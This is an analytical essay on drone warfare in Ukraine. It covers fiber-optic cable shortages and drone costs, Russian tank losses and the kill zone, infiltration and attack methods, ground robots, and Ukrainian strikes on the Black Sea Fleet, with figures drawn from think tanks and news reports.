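A drone with a 15-kilometer cable needs $60 of fiber at the old price and $450 at the new one. The increase of $390 is nearly the price of a whole basic FPV drone. Other quotes give different results:

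| Fiber price | Before, per km | After, per km | Added to a 15 km drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fiber in China, January 2025 to January 2026 | $2.33 | $5.83 | $53 |
| Ukrainian drone maker, early 2026 | $4–5 | $20 | $225–240 |
| Financial Times, spring 2026 | $4 | almost $30 | $390 |
| 50-kilometer spool, by May 2026 | $6 | $50 | $660 |

404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* gives the lowest fiber prices, and Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones* cites the Russian newspaper Vedomosti for the same increase. Those prices are for ordinary cable inside China before the spring rise. Most Ukrainian manufacturers buy their fiber through middlemen in the Gulf states, which helps explain why they pay more. Ukrainian News reports that Russian buyers were paying about 460 rubles per kilometer in January,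 up from 220 a year earlier.

Oleksiy Babenko, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, gave the $20 figure in Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*. Another maker, Yevhen Sukhynin, had a contract at $5 per kilometer when the supplier asked for about $20 more, according to OSINTukraine (2026). The last row uses a Ukrainian operator's report to DroneXL (2026) that the price of a 50-kilometer spool had risen from $300 to $2,500. In November a third company, BlueBird Tech, reported a tenfold increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations*. Five to eight times is a fair summary of the price rise Ukrainian makers faced, though some paid more.

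The war and AI data centers, which connect their processors with thick cables containing many fibers, both increased demand for optical fiber. The Chinese investment bank Huatai Securities expects sales of fiber for drones to reach 146 million kilometers in 2026, up 155 percent, which implies about 57 million in 2025. That agrees with Ukrainian News, which says Russia and Ukraine together used 50 to 60 million kilometers that year. Militarnyi says Russia alone used nearly 60 million, about 10.5 percent of world production, but that figure is probably the total for both countries.

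Huatai's forecast for 2026 looks too high. The Financial Times article gives planned FPV production of at least 3 million for Ukraine and 3.5 million for Russia, and every one of those drones would need 22 kilometers of fiber to reach the forecast. But even the 2025 total is large enough that the war could have raised the price without added demand from data centers. Nobody has shown how much of the increase came from the war and how much from data centers.

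Ukraine itself contributed to the fiber shortage. In April and May 2025 its drones struck Russia's only optical fiber plant, in Saransk, which had made about 4 million kilometers a year. Russia then had to buy from China, where suppliers raised prices for Russian buyers as much as threefold, according to The Insider's *How much are drone coils these days?*. The attack deprived Russia of an amount equal to perhaps 7 percent of the fiber drones used that year, but it also made Russia another large buyer in the Chinese market that supplies Ukraine.

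Fiber production can't catch up with demand quickly because factories draw fiber from expensive glass rods called preforms, and a new preform plant takes 18 to 24 months to build. Plants begun in early 2026 would open in late 2027 or early 2028. The American Ceramic Society reports that the main Chinese manufacturers have orders into early 2027 and that some have switched from standard telecom fiber to the grade used in drones and data centers.

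Russia has coped better because it buys centrally and in bulk. A Ukrainian trader told Clover and Langley that Russian buyers made direct agreements with Chinese suppliers and cared less about price, while Ukraine's orders went through hundreds of companies and middlemen. Militarnyi reports that manufacturers filled earlier contracts at a loss, so for a while even genuine contract prices were below what the drones cost to make.

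Many makers turned to radio control or to Starlink terminals, which cost about $300 each but leave the drone dependent on SpaceX. Optical fiber costs less than a terminal for ranges up to 75 kilometers if it is priced at $4 per kilometer, but only up to 10 kilometers at $30 per kilometer.

The shortage has also made fiber-optic drones much harder to justify except against strong jamming, where they are still a good buy. Suppose a radio-controlled drone costs $500, while a 15-kilometer fiber-optic one cost $600 before the shortage and $990 after it. Where jamming is heavy and only 10 percent of radio-controlled drones hit, the fiber-optic drone used to need a hit rate of 12 percent to match their cost per hit and now needs about 20 percent. Where 30 percent of radio-controlled drones hit, it used to need 36 percent and now needs about 59 percent.

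### What else raises the price of a working drone

Thermal cameras let crews fly at night, which more than doubles the hours they can work in a Ukrainian winter, when darkness lasts 14 hours. Bronk and Watling expected the camera to be the most expensive part of a small scout drone, ahead of its antenna and battery. They set a target price of $2,500 for such a drone, or $8,000 for a version that is harder to detect and copes better with bad weather.

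Better radios also make drones more expensive, but they reduce the number of people needed. Simple radios interfere with one another so badly that Ukrainian FPV teams often had to stay 500 meters apart. A commander who wants to attack one column with many drones may gain more from better radios than from extra drones that can't all fly at once.

A larger warhead makes the rest of the drone larger. A heavier charge needs more lift, which needs stronger motors and a bigger battery, which are heavy themselves. If the frame, motors and battery make up a share f of the total weight, a payload of m kilograms needs a drone weighing

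m / (1 − f)

If everything other than the charge makes up 70 percent of a drone's weight, a 1.5-kilogram charge needs a 5-kilogram drone, and a 5-kilogram charge needs a drone of about 17 kilograms. If a longer range raises that share to 80 percent, the 1.5-kilogram charge needs a 7.5-kilogram drone. Jet engines also raise the price of larger drones, and Bronk and Watling add that these engines make a drone less maneuverable near its target.

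Avoiding Chinese parts is expensive because Chinese companies have the largest markets. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates civilian drones, can spread its costs over customers worldwide. In 2024 Bronk and Watling found no competitive alternative to its small drones, because comparable Western ones were worse value for money. They add that safety certification in NATO countries increases costs and slows changes. Russia also depends on China. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* traces Russia's fiber and the mesh modems in its drones to Chinese suppliers.

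Terminal guidance, by contrast, has become cheap. Bondar puts the cost of an FPV module at $50 to $100, less than the fiber for a 15-kilometer drone now costs. But that figure isn't a guide to the cost of full autonomy. Bronk and Watling warn that people often imagine a $2,500 quadcopter with abilities that would probably require one costing about $80,000.

Swarm software has no well-documented public price. Its cost per drone would depend mostly on how many drones use it, because companies pay to develop software once and can then copy it almost for free. If a system cost $20 million to develop, that would add $20,000 to the cost of each drone in a fleet of 1,000, but $20 in a fleet of a million. The radios and computers would still add to the cost of every drone.

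### What lowers prices

Electronics keep getting cheaper. Davis calculates that a satellite navigation receiver now costs 0.13 percent of what it did in 1980. Hardware stores sell thermal cameras. Cheaper parts let manufacturers add features to a drone without raising its price. Davis also notes that one Ukrainian company makes more than 30,000 drones a month, so the cost of tools and engineering per drone is very small.

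Simpler designs also keep costs down. Bronk and Watling advise armies to build each drone for one narrow task and leave out anything that task doesn't require. A drone meant to explode on its first flight doesn't need landing gear or a motor that lasts for years. But simplifying too far can cancel the savings, since a drone with a poor radio may fail when the enemy jams it.

Ukraine has tried to make manufacturers compete. More than 500 combat units order from an online store that delivers one in five of the drones the state's procurement agency buys (Mukhina, 2026, *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist*). Units that choose their own drones can stop ordering ones that fail. In June 2026, Ukraine also announced its first competitive tender for mid-range strike drones (Kostenko, 2026). The tender specified the required performance instead of naming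 models, so a new company could win with a cheaper design. Neither report shows how far prices fell.

Competition between manufacturers can conflict with the savings from large orders. Hundreds of small manufacturers compete on price and try new designs, but each is a minor customer for Chinese fiber suppliers. Large orders of a single model lower its price, but they can leave an army with warehouses full of drones that the enemy has learned to jam. Bronk and Watling propose buying subsystems separately, so that an army can replace the radio without replacing the drone.

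### The 2024 forecast that effective drones would not stay cheap

*How cheap drones are transforming warfare in Ukraine* (The Economist, February 2024) reported on research by Jack Watling and colleagues at RUSI, based partly on Ukrainian military data. The researchers doubted that drones could stay cheap as armies got used to defending against them. An FPV drone with a good chance of reaching and killing an armored vehicle would need an infrared sensor, a radio that resists interference from nearby drones, a fairly large antenna and enough thrust to carry 5 kilograms of explosive.

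The forecast was right that defenses would force armies to add expensive equipment to drones. Russia has put jet engines on its Shaheds, and fiber can now at least double the price of an FPV drone. Fiber caused the biggest price shock, but it wasn't on the forecast's list of parts. Russia first fielded fiber-optic FPV drones that spring, after the forecast. The price of fiber has since risen because of a shortage that may end in a couple of years.

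Watling's team was less accurate about what most drones would look like. Armies still use basic FPV drones in enormous numbers, partly because few of their targets are tanks, and a 1.5-kilogram charge is enough against a soldier or a pickup truck. Guidance also turned out cheaper than Bronk and Watling expected in April 2024, when they thought object recognition and other AI features would probably cost too much for small scout drones.

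Even against armor, a better drone doesn't always cost less per vehicle stopped. Ukrainian special operators needed 10 to 15 FPV drones to stop a heavily modified vehicle, or $5,000 to $7,500 at $500 each. A $3,000 drone would have to stop the vehicle in about two attempts to match that. Bronk and Watling estimate that Russia's Lancet takes two or three launches for each vehicle without reactive armor. At $30,000 per Lancet, that is $60,000 to $90,000, roughly ten times as much as the FPV drones.

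This comparison favors the cheap drone because it leaves out crews and time. Fifteen flights at Jajcay's pace of 15 minutes each take one crew almost four hours, which is too long to stop an attacking column. Bronk and Watling also found that jamming kept FPV drones from flying for large parts of the day, when a low cost per hit didn't help. They therefore wanted more reliable drones for stopping an armored assault and considered FPV drones a useful extra for small infantry units.

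Davis expects the opposite trend, with components becoming so cheap that armies use ever more drones. He also describes what he calls the Red Queen effect, in which each side has to keep improving just to hold its position, like the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place. Both forecasts can be right, because cheaper components reduce the price of a fixed model, while the enemy's countermeasures increase the number of components that a working drone needs.

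The two effects have roughly canceled out so far for radio-controlled FPV drones. Prices have stayed around $400 to $500 and published hit rates haven't clearly changed since 2024, so the drones used for each hit have probably continued to cost between about $1,000 and $2,500 in total. That cost would rise if jammers became common enough to protect ordinary infantry and trucks as well as armored vehicles, because infantry and trucks are the easy targets that keep the average down.

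## Tanks and movement on the ground under drone attack

Tanks have become rare near the front in Ukraine. Watling reports that Ukrainian reconnaissance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometers of the front in the first 24 days of August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. Drones are the most obvious cause, but the decline may also reflect Russia's earlier loss of thousands of tanks, many of them before FPV drones were common, and its infantry's shift to advancing on foot in very small groups.

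### Armored losses since 2022

The Oryx blog's count of lost Russian tanks, based on photographs, had passed 1,000 by September 3, 2022, according to Defence Blog's *Russia has lost over 1,000 tanks in Putin's war with Ukraine*. It passed 2,000 around the middle of 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Tank Losses in Ukraine Surpass 2,000*. The U.S. Army's *Historical Armor Losses* cites 4,030 for June 1, 2025, and The Insider's *OSINT project Oryx puts Russia's confirmed losses in Ukraine at 4,390 tanks* gives 4,390 for 2026.

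| Period | Russian tanks added to the count | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| February to September 2022 | 1,000 | 160 |
| September 2022 to mid-2023 | 1,000 | about 110 |
| Mid-2023 to June 2025 | 2,030 | about 85 |
| June 2025 to 2026 | 360 | 50 or fewer |

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a British think tank, estimated that Russia lost about 1,120 tanks in the year to early 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia refits old tanks after losing 3,000*, and about 1,400 in 2024, according to The Lowdown Blog's *Negotiations Effect?* (2025). Ukraine's official claims are much higher. When the blog Oryx had found 2,001 lost Russian tanks, Ukraine claimed 3,802. Oryx contributor Jakub Janovsky thought the real number might be up to 20 percent above Oryx's count, which would still make Ukraine's claim almost 60 percent too high.

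The best recent total for Ukraine combines tanks with other armored vehicles. By late May 2026, Ukraine had lost 5,834 of these vehicles and Russia 14,012, according to *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, May 27, 2026* (2026) from Russia Matters, a Harvard project that compiles data on the war. That is 2.4 Russian vehicles for each Ukrainian one. The commentary site 19FortyFive puts the ratio at 4 to 1 during the initial invasion, 5 to 1 when Russia captured Avdiivka in early 2024, and 2 to 1 by May 2025.

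Russian vehicle losses have since slowed to about 14 a week, from an average of 69 a week up to December 2025. Russia Matters put the total at 13,665 in *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, Dec. 3, 2025* (2025) and at 14,044 in *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, June 17, 2026* (2026).

Oryx records the state of each vehicle but not which weapon hit it. Of the first 2,001 tanks, 1,238 were destroyed, 106 were damaged, 113 were abandoned and 544 were captured. So about a third were abandoned or captured, though a mine or a shell may have stopped some of them first. Russia lost almost half of the 4,390 tanks by mid-2023, before either army had millions of FPV drones, which limits how many of the losses drones can explain. Drones probably caused a large share of the later losses, but no public count shows how large.

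### Fewer tanks lost or fewer tanks sent

An army can lose fewer tanks even when each one it sends forward is in more danger, because its losses also depend on how many it sends. If it sends 100 tanks and loses 20 percent, it loses 20. If it then sends only 20 and loses half, it loses 10, although each tank sent was two and a half times as likely to be lost.

Something like this seems to have happened to Russia. The number of Russian tanks that Ukraine detected fell by at least 95 percent between May 2023 and August 2025, while the rate of photographed losses fell by only about half. This comparison gives no sign that tanks had become safer, but it is crude, because the two searches covered different areas and Russia was preparing to meet a Ukrainian offensive in May 2023.

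Russia might have kept tanks back because it was running out of them. OSINTukraine gives this explanation for a fall in losses in early 2025. In February 2025 the IISS predicted that Russia wouldn't have enough tanks for offensives beyond early 2026. In Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Running on empty* (2025), Ivan Stupak, a former Ukrainian intelligence officer, thought it very premature to say Russia had run out and cited estimates of 250 to 300 new T-90s a year, but the Israeli analyst David Sharp said only scrap was left in storage. Janovsky put production at no more than 200 a year, according to Trench Art's *Russia Just Lost Its 4,000th Tank in Ukraine*.

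By the end of 2025, the evidence suggested a deliberate choice. Trench Art's *Russia Has More Armored Vehicles Now Than In 2022* reports an open-source analyst's estimate that Russia's entire armored fleet would stay above its 2022 size until at least 2030 if losses stayed at 2025 levels. The number of tanks had declined only slightly. Janes' *Russia regenerates its tank force* (2025) describes a fleet rebuilt around three modernized types. The IISS forecast was wrong partly because Russia's tank losses fell from their 2024 rate.

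Keeping tanks back moved the danger to other vehicles and to soldiers. Russian infantry rode to attacks on motorcycles and in compact cars and golf carts. Ukraine's General Staff claimed that 1,000 Russian vehicles a month were destroyed in mid-2024 and 3,000 a month by the end of the year, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia struggles to replace 4,000 lost tanks as tank revival slows*. These are official claims, so the increase is more credible than the totals.

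### How the kill zone works

In October 2025, Watling described a contested zone, usually about 15 kilometers across, where both sides have scattered positions and neither has full control. The area beyond it, which Ukrainian commanders call the middle battle area, extends about another 30 kilometers. Artillery, drone crews and jammers affect the fighting from there. Ukraine's drones have created an attrition belt about 30 kilometers deep in which they can systematically hunt Russian forces.

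Other sources give different widths, partly because they measure different things. In May 2026, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) put the kill zone at 15 to 25 kilometers from the front (*Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*, 2026). The Hoover Institution essay gives 20 to 50 kilometers, with only 10 to 30 infantry soldiers on the line in a typical square kilometer of the front.

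Suppose 30 drone crews are within reach of a column that needs half an hour to cross the contested zone. If each crew can fly one drone every 15 minutes, together they can send 60. If it takes 12 drones to stop a well-protected vehicle, they can stop five. That would be every vehicle in a column of five, but 15 vehicles in a column of 20 would get through. By this arithmetic, which is the same as in the saturation formula, a large attack should succeed where a small one fails.

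Large attacks fail because the defender sees them coming and adds to its defenses. Watling found that Ukrainian forces routinely laid mines on the expected route while the Russians were still assembling. Crews in neighboring sectors can join the defense because their drones don't need a line of sight from the ground. If the defender triples the number of crews in reach, it stops 15 of the 20 vehicles. Precise weapons can also target the vehicles that matter most, such as the few engineering vehicles needed to cross a minefield. Once drones have hit those, the tanks behind them can't get through.

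An attack that gets through still needs ammunition, fuel and replacements, which have to cross the same ground. Watling says defenders can often hit these supplies more easily than the troops who are fighting. The attackers then run short and slow down, which gives the defenders time to rebuild their line.

A defender can cut off a position without stopping all traffic if the army sending replacements loses at least as many soldiers on the way as it delivers. Two stretches of road with a 30 percent loss on each are enough, because only 49 percent of the soldiers get past both.

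CSIS's *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* reports that infantry often have to walk the last 10 to 15 kilometers because vehicles can't safely drive there. Medical posts may be more than 7 kilometers behind the forward positions, and a ground robot carrying a wounded soldier often needs two to three hours to reach one. In 2026 Ukraine extended its drone attacks much farther behind the front. By May its drones were attacking supply routes 50 to 90 kilometers back in the Luhansk region, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 31, 2026*.

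### Cages, jammers and active protection

Good protection can keep a tank useful even when it can't prevent hits. Watling found that suitably modified armor could survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage. One Ukrainian platoon had operated four captured Russian tanks for over a year. The crews expected between two and 12 hits per operation and regularly replaced the added armor, but the tanks were still in good condition. The platoon's experience helps balance the impression left by videos of burning tanks, though it may be unrepresentative because platoons that lost their tanks would not have been available to interview.

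Heavier protection has drawbacks. Russia's "turtle tanks" have a metal shell that covers most of the vehicle and limits how far the turret can turn, so the crew can't easily aim to the side. Ukrainian crews consider this counterproductive and hang protective screens from the turret instead. They also value quick repairs more than thick armor, and commanders complain that Western tanks are too heavy and spend too long in the workshop.

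A jammer on a vehicle can stop ordinary radio-controlled drones, but it also disrupts the radios and drones of the unit it protects. Units have to coordinate their jamming down to individual platoons, and Watling says ground attacks can fail when they don't. Engineers also put nets over supply roads. Nobody has published how much either measure reduces losses per trip.

Russia has adapted its Arena-M active protection system, which was designed to shoot down antitank missiles and shells, for use against drones. In late July 2026, Russia attacked near Dobropillya with seven to nine tanks and two other armored vehicles. According to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 9, 2026* (2026), Ukrainian sources said the system on one tank intercepted seven FPV drones and raised the number of drones needed to destroy the tank by 15 to 20. The seven interceptions explain only part of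 that increase, so some drones must have missed or failed for other reasons.

Twenty extra drones at $500 each cost $10,000, which is trivial compared with the price of a tank. The delay matters more, because one crew would need five hours to fly all 20, so the defender must have many crews nearby. But a Russian military blogger said the Arena-M active protection system holds only 12 rounds. The system also does nothing against mines, and the attack failed.

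Tanks can also avoid the most exposed ground by firing from cover several kilometers back, as artillery does. This protects them but gives up most of what distinguishes a tank from a howitzer. Watling judges that artillery can be highly survivable if crews keep their guns dug in under screens, check for drones before firing and fire no more than about ten rounds at a time. Ukrainian analysts estimated that drone strikes had destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as Ukraine publicly claimed, because Russia had recovered and repaired many of the others.

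Bad weather can protect an attack from drones better than cages on the vehicles can. In November 2025 Russian forces used poor visibility to take about ten vehicles across a river near Novopavlivka and land infantry in the town. Ukrainian forces noticed too late to prevent this but still hit two tanks and five infantry fighting vehicles, according to a Ukrainian volunteer cited in ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 15, 2025* (2025).

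### Infiltration in small groups

Russia has mainly responded to the kill zone by sending fewer soldiers at a time. In August 2025 they usually moved in groups of two to five, carrying several days of supplies and hiding from thermal cameras under special sheeting. A command post followed them by drone and directed them by radio to a hiding place near or behind Ukrainian positions. By 2026 ISW was describing groups of one to three.

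The infiltrators reveal where Ukrainian positions are and which gaps are unwatched. They also disrupt supplies, and Ukrainian drone crews expose themselves to attack when they search for them. Once enough infiltrators have gathered and the weather is bad, larger groups rush toward the boundaries between Ukrainian units on buggies, motorcycles and sometimes armored vehicles.

These tactics work best against a thinly held line, because drones can watch the gaps in it but can't occupy them. The Moscow Times (2025) links the tactics to Ukraine's shrinking supply of soldiers, and Watling says Ukraine's shortage of infantry made them possible.

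Infiltration saves vehicles, but many soldiers die. A Russian source cited by ISW said that 10 percent or fewer of the soldiers who attacked toward the village of Zakharivka in the summer of 2026 reached it. The figure covers one bad sector, and the source was complaining about false claims of success, but a Russian source is unlikely to invent Russian losses.

### Whether drones favor the defender of ground

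Russia's advance accelerated in 2025, even as Ukraine got more drones, and then nearly stopped in 2026. This suggests that drones do not simply favor the defender.

| Period | Net Russian gain per day |
|---|---|
| First five weeks of the invasion, 2022 | over 3,000 km² |
| 2024 | 9.8 km² |
| 2025 | 13.2 km² |
| January–April 2026 | 2.9 km² |
| October 2026 | −0.9 km² |
| November 2026 | 0.7 km² |

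The first three rows are based on CSIS totals, and the fourth comes from ISW. The October figure comes from Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026). There is no comparable figure for 2023, when Ukraine's summer offensive failed and the front largely stopped moving.

Sources disagree on whether Russia gained or lost ground in November. Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, cite ISW's estimate of a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometers. Kostenko (2026), of the Ukrainian site DSnews, reports a net Russian loss, with Ukraine regaining 88 square kilometers. Russia had seized about 701 square kilometers the previous November, according to The European Conservative's *Russia Records Largest Territorial Gains in a Year*, so its advance had nearly stopped by either count.

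Individual Russian offensives have also been slow, by CSIS's calculations. Russia advanced toward and into Pokrovsk at about 70 meters a day from February 2024 to January 2026, slower than the Allies at the Somme in 1916. Near Chasiv Yar, it advanced 15 meters a day. The fastest recent offensive, toward Huliaipole in late 2025, averaged 297 meters a day.

Russia has also suffered more casualties for each square kilometer it gains. CSIS estimates 415,000 Russian casualties in 2025, or about 86 for each square kilometer seized. In November 2026 Ukraine counted 68,104 Russians killed or seriously wounded, while Russia seized or consolidated 197 square kilometers. That is about 350 casualties per square kilometer. The 2026 casualty count comes from one side in the war, and infiltrators had already reached some of the 197 square kilometers. Even if the true number of casualties were half Ukraine's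 count, the rate would still be about twice that of 2025.

Drones helped Russia attack in 2025. According to Kyiv Post's *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 31, 2025* (2025), Russia advanced faster that year because of new technology and assault tactics. Its drones cut supply roads and hunted Ukrainian drone crews, and its infantry infiltrated the weakened line. In 2026 Ukraine regained the advantage. Pavlo Palisa, deputy head of Ukraine's presidential office, said in April that Ukraine had 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one. Russia's advance slowed, and Ukraine began to take ground.

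The side with more working drones and crews in a sector does better, whether it is attacking or defending. When the two sides are roughly equal in drones, the drones still seem to help the defender, because attackers have to move and bring supplies across open ground. Hammes predicted this effect, but it is smaller than the slow pace of the front would imply, because the front had already stopped moving before drones dominated it.

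### The attack method Watling saw succeeding

By August 2025 some of Ukraine's better units had found a way to attack through the kill zone. They divided an operation into about seven phases over five to ten days:

1. Survey: find the enemy's supply routes, guns, air defenses, jammers and drone crews.
2. Isolate: destroy those supporting weapons and block the routes into the sector with mines and drones.
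3. Degrade: attack command posts, ammunition and fighting positions inside the sector.
4. Fix: keep FPV drones overhead so that the defenders can't move.
5. Suppress: use artillery, rockets, jamming and guns on ground robots to keep the defenders under cover.
6. Close and destroy: send infantry with tanks and armored carriers to clear the positions.
7. Consolidate: bring in fresh infantry, who dig new positions.

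The first three phases take one or two days each. The next three follow in quick succession, preferably in bad weather. Commanders can call off the attack at any point. Jamming during the assault makes it hard for the attackers to use their own FPV drones, so unguided artillery is especially useful then.

Ukrainian officers said units lost about 5 percent of the force in successful attacks of this kind on good terrain and 10 percent on bad terrain. Failed assaults without the method lost up to 50 percent. The comparison exaggerates the benefit because it sets successes with the method against failures without it. The numbers also come from only two commanders, who lead some of Ukraine's best troops. Still, the method should reduce losses because it lets commanders stop an attack early.

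The method is slow and needs a lot of support. Watling estimates that one company's attack may require a whole battalion of supporting forces. At 5 percent losses per sector, a force that took ten sectors in a row without replacements would lose 40 percent of its strength and need at least 50 days. The method can win ground steadily, but it does not allow the fast breakthroughs that armies hoped to make with tanks.

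Armor is still necessary in the sixth phase. Tanks can kill defenders who reveal themselves, and they draw fire that would otherwise hit the infantry. Armored carriers protect soldiers from fragments as they approach. Ukrainian forces consider the carriers even more important than tanks because they also bring supplies and evacuate the wounded. A brigade typically has a company of tanks and uses them a platoon at a time.

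Russia came close in 2025 to showing that an army can keep its tanks back and still take ground, which would support calling tanks obsolete. It advanced about a third faster than in 2024 while using very few of them. But it suffered hundreds of thousands of casualties, and Watling reports that it later increased its use of armor again for deliberate attacks. Tanks are less central than they were if commanders save them for the last hours of a ten-day operation, but they still do a job that drones haven't taken over.

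### The return of mechanized attacks

In 2026 Ukraine counterattacked frequently with armored vehicles for the first time since 2023, according to ISW's May 25 report. In March, Ukrainian vehicles near Oleksandrivka got 19 kilometers behind positions where Russian troops had previously been seen. In May, others near Borova got two to five kilometers behind such positions.

Where the front consists of small, scattered positions, a few vehicles can drive a long way past them, so these distances don't mean that Ukraine captured everything in between. The ground it kept is a better measure. In February, Ukraine regained a net 165 square kilometers in the south, according to *ISW*, Euromaidan Press' summary of an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War. That was a substantial gain by the standards of this war, though Russia took about that much ground every two weeks, on average, in 2025.

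ISW attributes the success to months of preparation:

- Ukraine attacked Russian air defenses and radars, with at least 107 strikes between November 2025 and May 2026 that ISW could confirm from images.
- Its drones disrupted the roads and railways that supplied Russian troops.
- It hunted Russian drone crews and launch sites and shot down more reconnaissance drones, then concentrated its own drones where it meant to attack. A Russian blogger claimed that Ukraine had sent 300 to 400 drones at once into one small area.

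Russia's loss of Starlink in February helped too, but ISW says the southern operation had begun by January 29, before the cutoff.

Watling watched Ukrainian units attack with tanks in the summer of 2025, and Russian armor entered Novopavlivka that November, so ISW goes too far when it says that bringing mechanized forces this close to Russia's kill zone was "categorically impossible" that year. Ukraine did so more often in 2026, and its vehicles got farther. ISW also says neither side can yet carry out operational maneuver, meaning movement by large forces that changes a whole campaign, and it expects Russia to find countermeasures.

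Ukraine kept gaining ground into the fall, notably in Operation Vivaldi around Lyman. Its forces liberated at least 130 square kilometers in August, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026). In October, Russia lost ground in every sector except Sumy and Zaporizhzhia, according to *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026). But these movements are still small. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) reports that Ukraine gained nothing in the last week of November and that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has very likely run out of strength.

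### Ground robots in assaults

In 2026 Ukraine reported capturing a Russian position using only ground robots and aerial drones. If the report is accurate, this is an important first, because the usual objection to drones is that they can destroy a position but not take it. The capture is much weaker evidence that robots can hold ground. A few soldiers cut off from supplies may surrender to a machine, but an army still has to watch the captured position, repair the robots and deal with the next group of infiltrators.

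Robots have a better record at carrying supplies, and by mid-2026 Ukrainian ground robots were carrying out thousands of missions a month, according to the Hoover Institution essay. They are easier to control remotely than FPV drones because they move more slowly. During a two-second video delay, a robot moving at 12 kilometers an hour travels about 7 meters, while an FPV drone at 100 kilometers an hour travels 56. But the robot's low speed also makes it an easy target, since it needs more than an hour to cross a 15-kilometer zone.

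The Hoover essay puts the price of a typical robot at $24,000 and cites Ukrainian manufacturers who say a brigade could buy 77 of them for the price of one infantry fighting vehicle. That implies the vehicle costs about $1.8 million. The robots are the better buy for bringing ammunition to an isolated position, if the brigade accepts that some won't arrive. But 77 supply robots can't bring a squad of soldiers to a trench under fire, so the comparison is of little use for judging the final assault. The essay concludes that robots will probably fight alongside crewed armor, if air defenses and better protection let the armor cross the kill zone again.

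### Why the front barely moves

Drones are the most likely reason large armored attacks fail today. According to the U.S. Army's study, drones keep both armies from gathering forces near the front for attacks by a battalion or more. ISW's account of 2026 supports this, because Ukrainian vehicles got through after Ukraine had suppressed Russian drones.

But the timing shows that drones didn't create the stalemate. Ukraine's offensive failed in 2023, before the huge expansion of its drone force in 2024. Mines, trenches and artillery had already made it very hard to advance, and they still do. ISW lists all three among the things that would stop Russian tanks even if Arena-M defeated every drone. In an essay for the American think tank AEI, Frederick Kagan treats drones, artillery, rockets and jamming as parts of a single system. It may not make much sense to separate their effects, since drones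 now lay many of the mines and direct much of the artillery.

A shortage of infantry explains which way the front line moves better than it explains the stalemate. In 2025 Ukraine had too few soldiers to close the gaps that Russian infiltrators used. From December 2025 Russia was reportedly losing more soldiers than it recruited, which may have slowed its advance in 2026 as much as Ukraine's drones did. The two causes overlap because drones inflicted many of those losses.

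Others blame poor skill. CSIS attributes Russia's casualties partly to its failure to combine infantry, armor, artillery and aircraft effectively. Watling thinks Russia has the resources to do much better but keeps sending undertrained infantry and fails to exploit the openings its drones create. Oliviero and Halton, writing for the Modern War Institute, compare drones to submarines, which can deny an area to the enemy but can't control it. They argue that armies will break the stalemate by relearning how to combine weapons, and that spending on drones has probably taken resources away from the mobile forces that could do so.

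The successful Ukrainian attacks of 2025 and 2026 support the argument about skill, since the same army did much better with similar weapons when it prepared carefully. They give less support to the idea that drones are just another antitank weapon. Armies facing earlier antitank missiles didn't have to spend days hunting missile crews across 45 kilometers of ground before a platoon of tanks could move. A better-trained army with more aircraft and artillery would still have to hunt drone crews this way, though it might do so faster.

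## Warships, aircraft and air bases under drone attack

Russia has lost more than 4,000 tanks and still has a large armored force, but its biggest warships and bombers are much harder to replace. Russia can't easily reinforce its Black Sea fleet because Turkey restricts the passage of warships into the sea, and it stopped building Tu-95 bombers in the 1990s. A few successful attacks on these ships and bombers can matter a great deal, even if most drones fail.

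### How Ukraine drove back the Black Sea Fleet

Within days of Russia's invasion, Ukraine had almost no navy. It scuttled its flagship as Russian troops approached, according to RUSI's *Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine’s Success in the Black Sea*. It fought the Russian fleet with missiles, aerial drones and sea drones. A sea drone is a small uncrewed boat packed with explosives, which a pilot steers over a satellite link.

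BlackSeaNews' *Database of Ukrainian Attacks on Russian Ships* puts the Black Sea Fleet at roughly 80 warships and boats in February 2022 and lists 62 successful attacks by April 2026. The compilers are Ukrainian, some entries rest on official claims, and several ships appear more than once. The table shows the main losses from that list, plus the corvette Merkury, which Ukraine sank in Libya in November 2026.

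| Date | Ship | Weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Landing ship Saratov | Ballistic missile | Destroyed |
| April 2022 | Cruiser Moskva | Two Neptune missiles | Destroyed |
| June 2022 | Rescue tug Vasiliy Bekh | Two Harpoon missiles | Destroyed |
| September 2023 | Landing ship Minsk | Probably a Storm Shadow missile | Badly damaged |
| September 2023, August 2024 | Submarine Rostov-on-Don | Missiles in both attacks | Sunk |
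| November 2023 | Corvette Askold | Probably two Storm Shadows | Badly damaged |
| December 2023 | Landing ship Novocherkassk | Probably a Storm Shadow | Destroyed |
| February 2024 | Corvette Ivanovets | Sea drones | Destroyed |
| February 2024 | Landing ship Caesar Kunikov | Sea drones | Destroyed |
| March 2024 | Patrol ship Sergei Kotov | Sea drones | Destroyed |
| May 2024 | Corvette Tsiklon | Unclear | Destroyed |
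| December 2025 | Kilo-class submarine | Underwater drone | Critically damaged |
| November 2026 | Corvette Merkury | Sea drones | Sunk |

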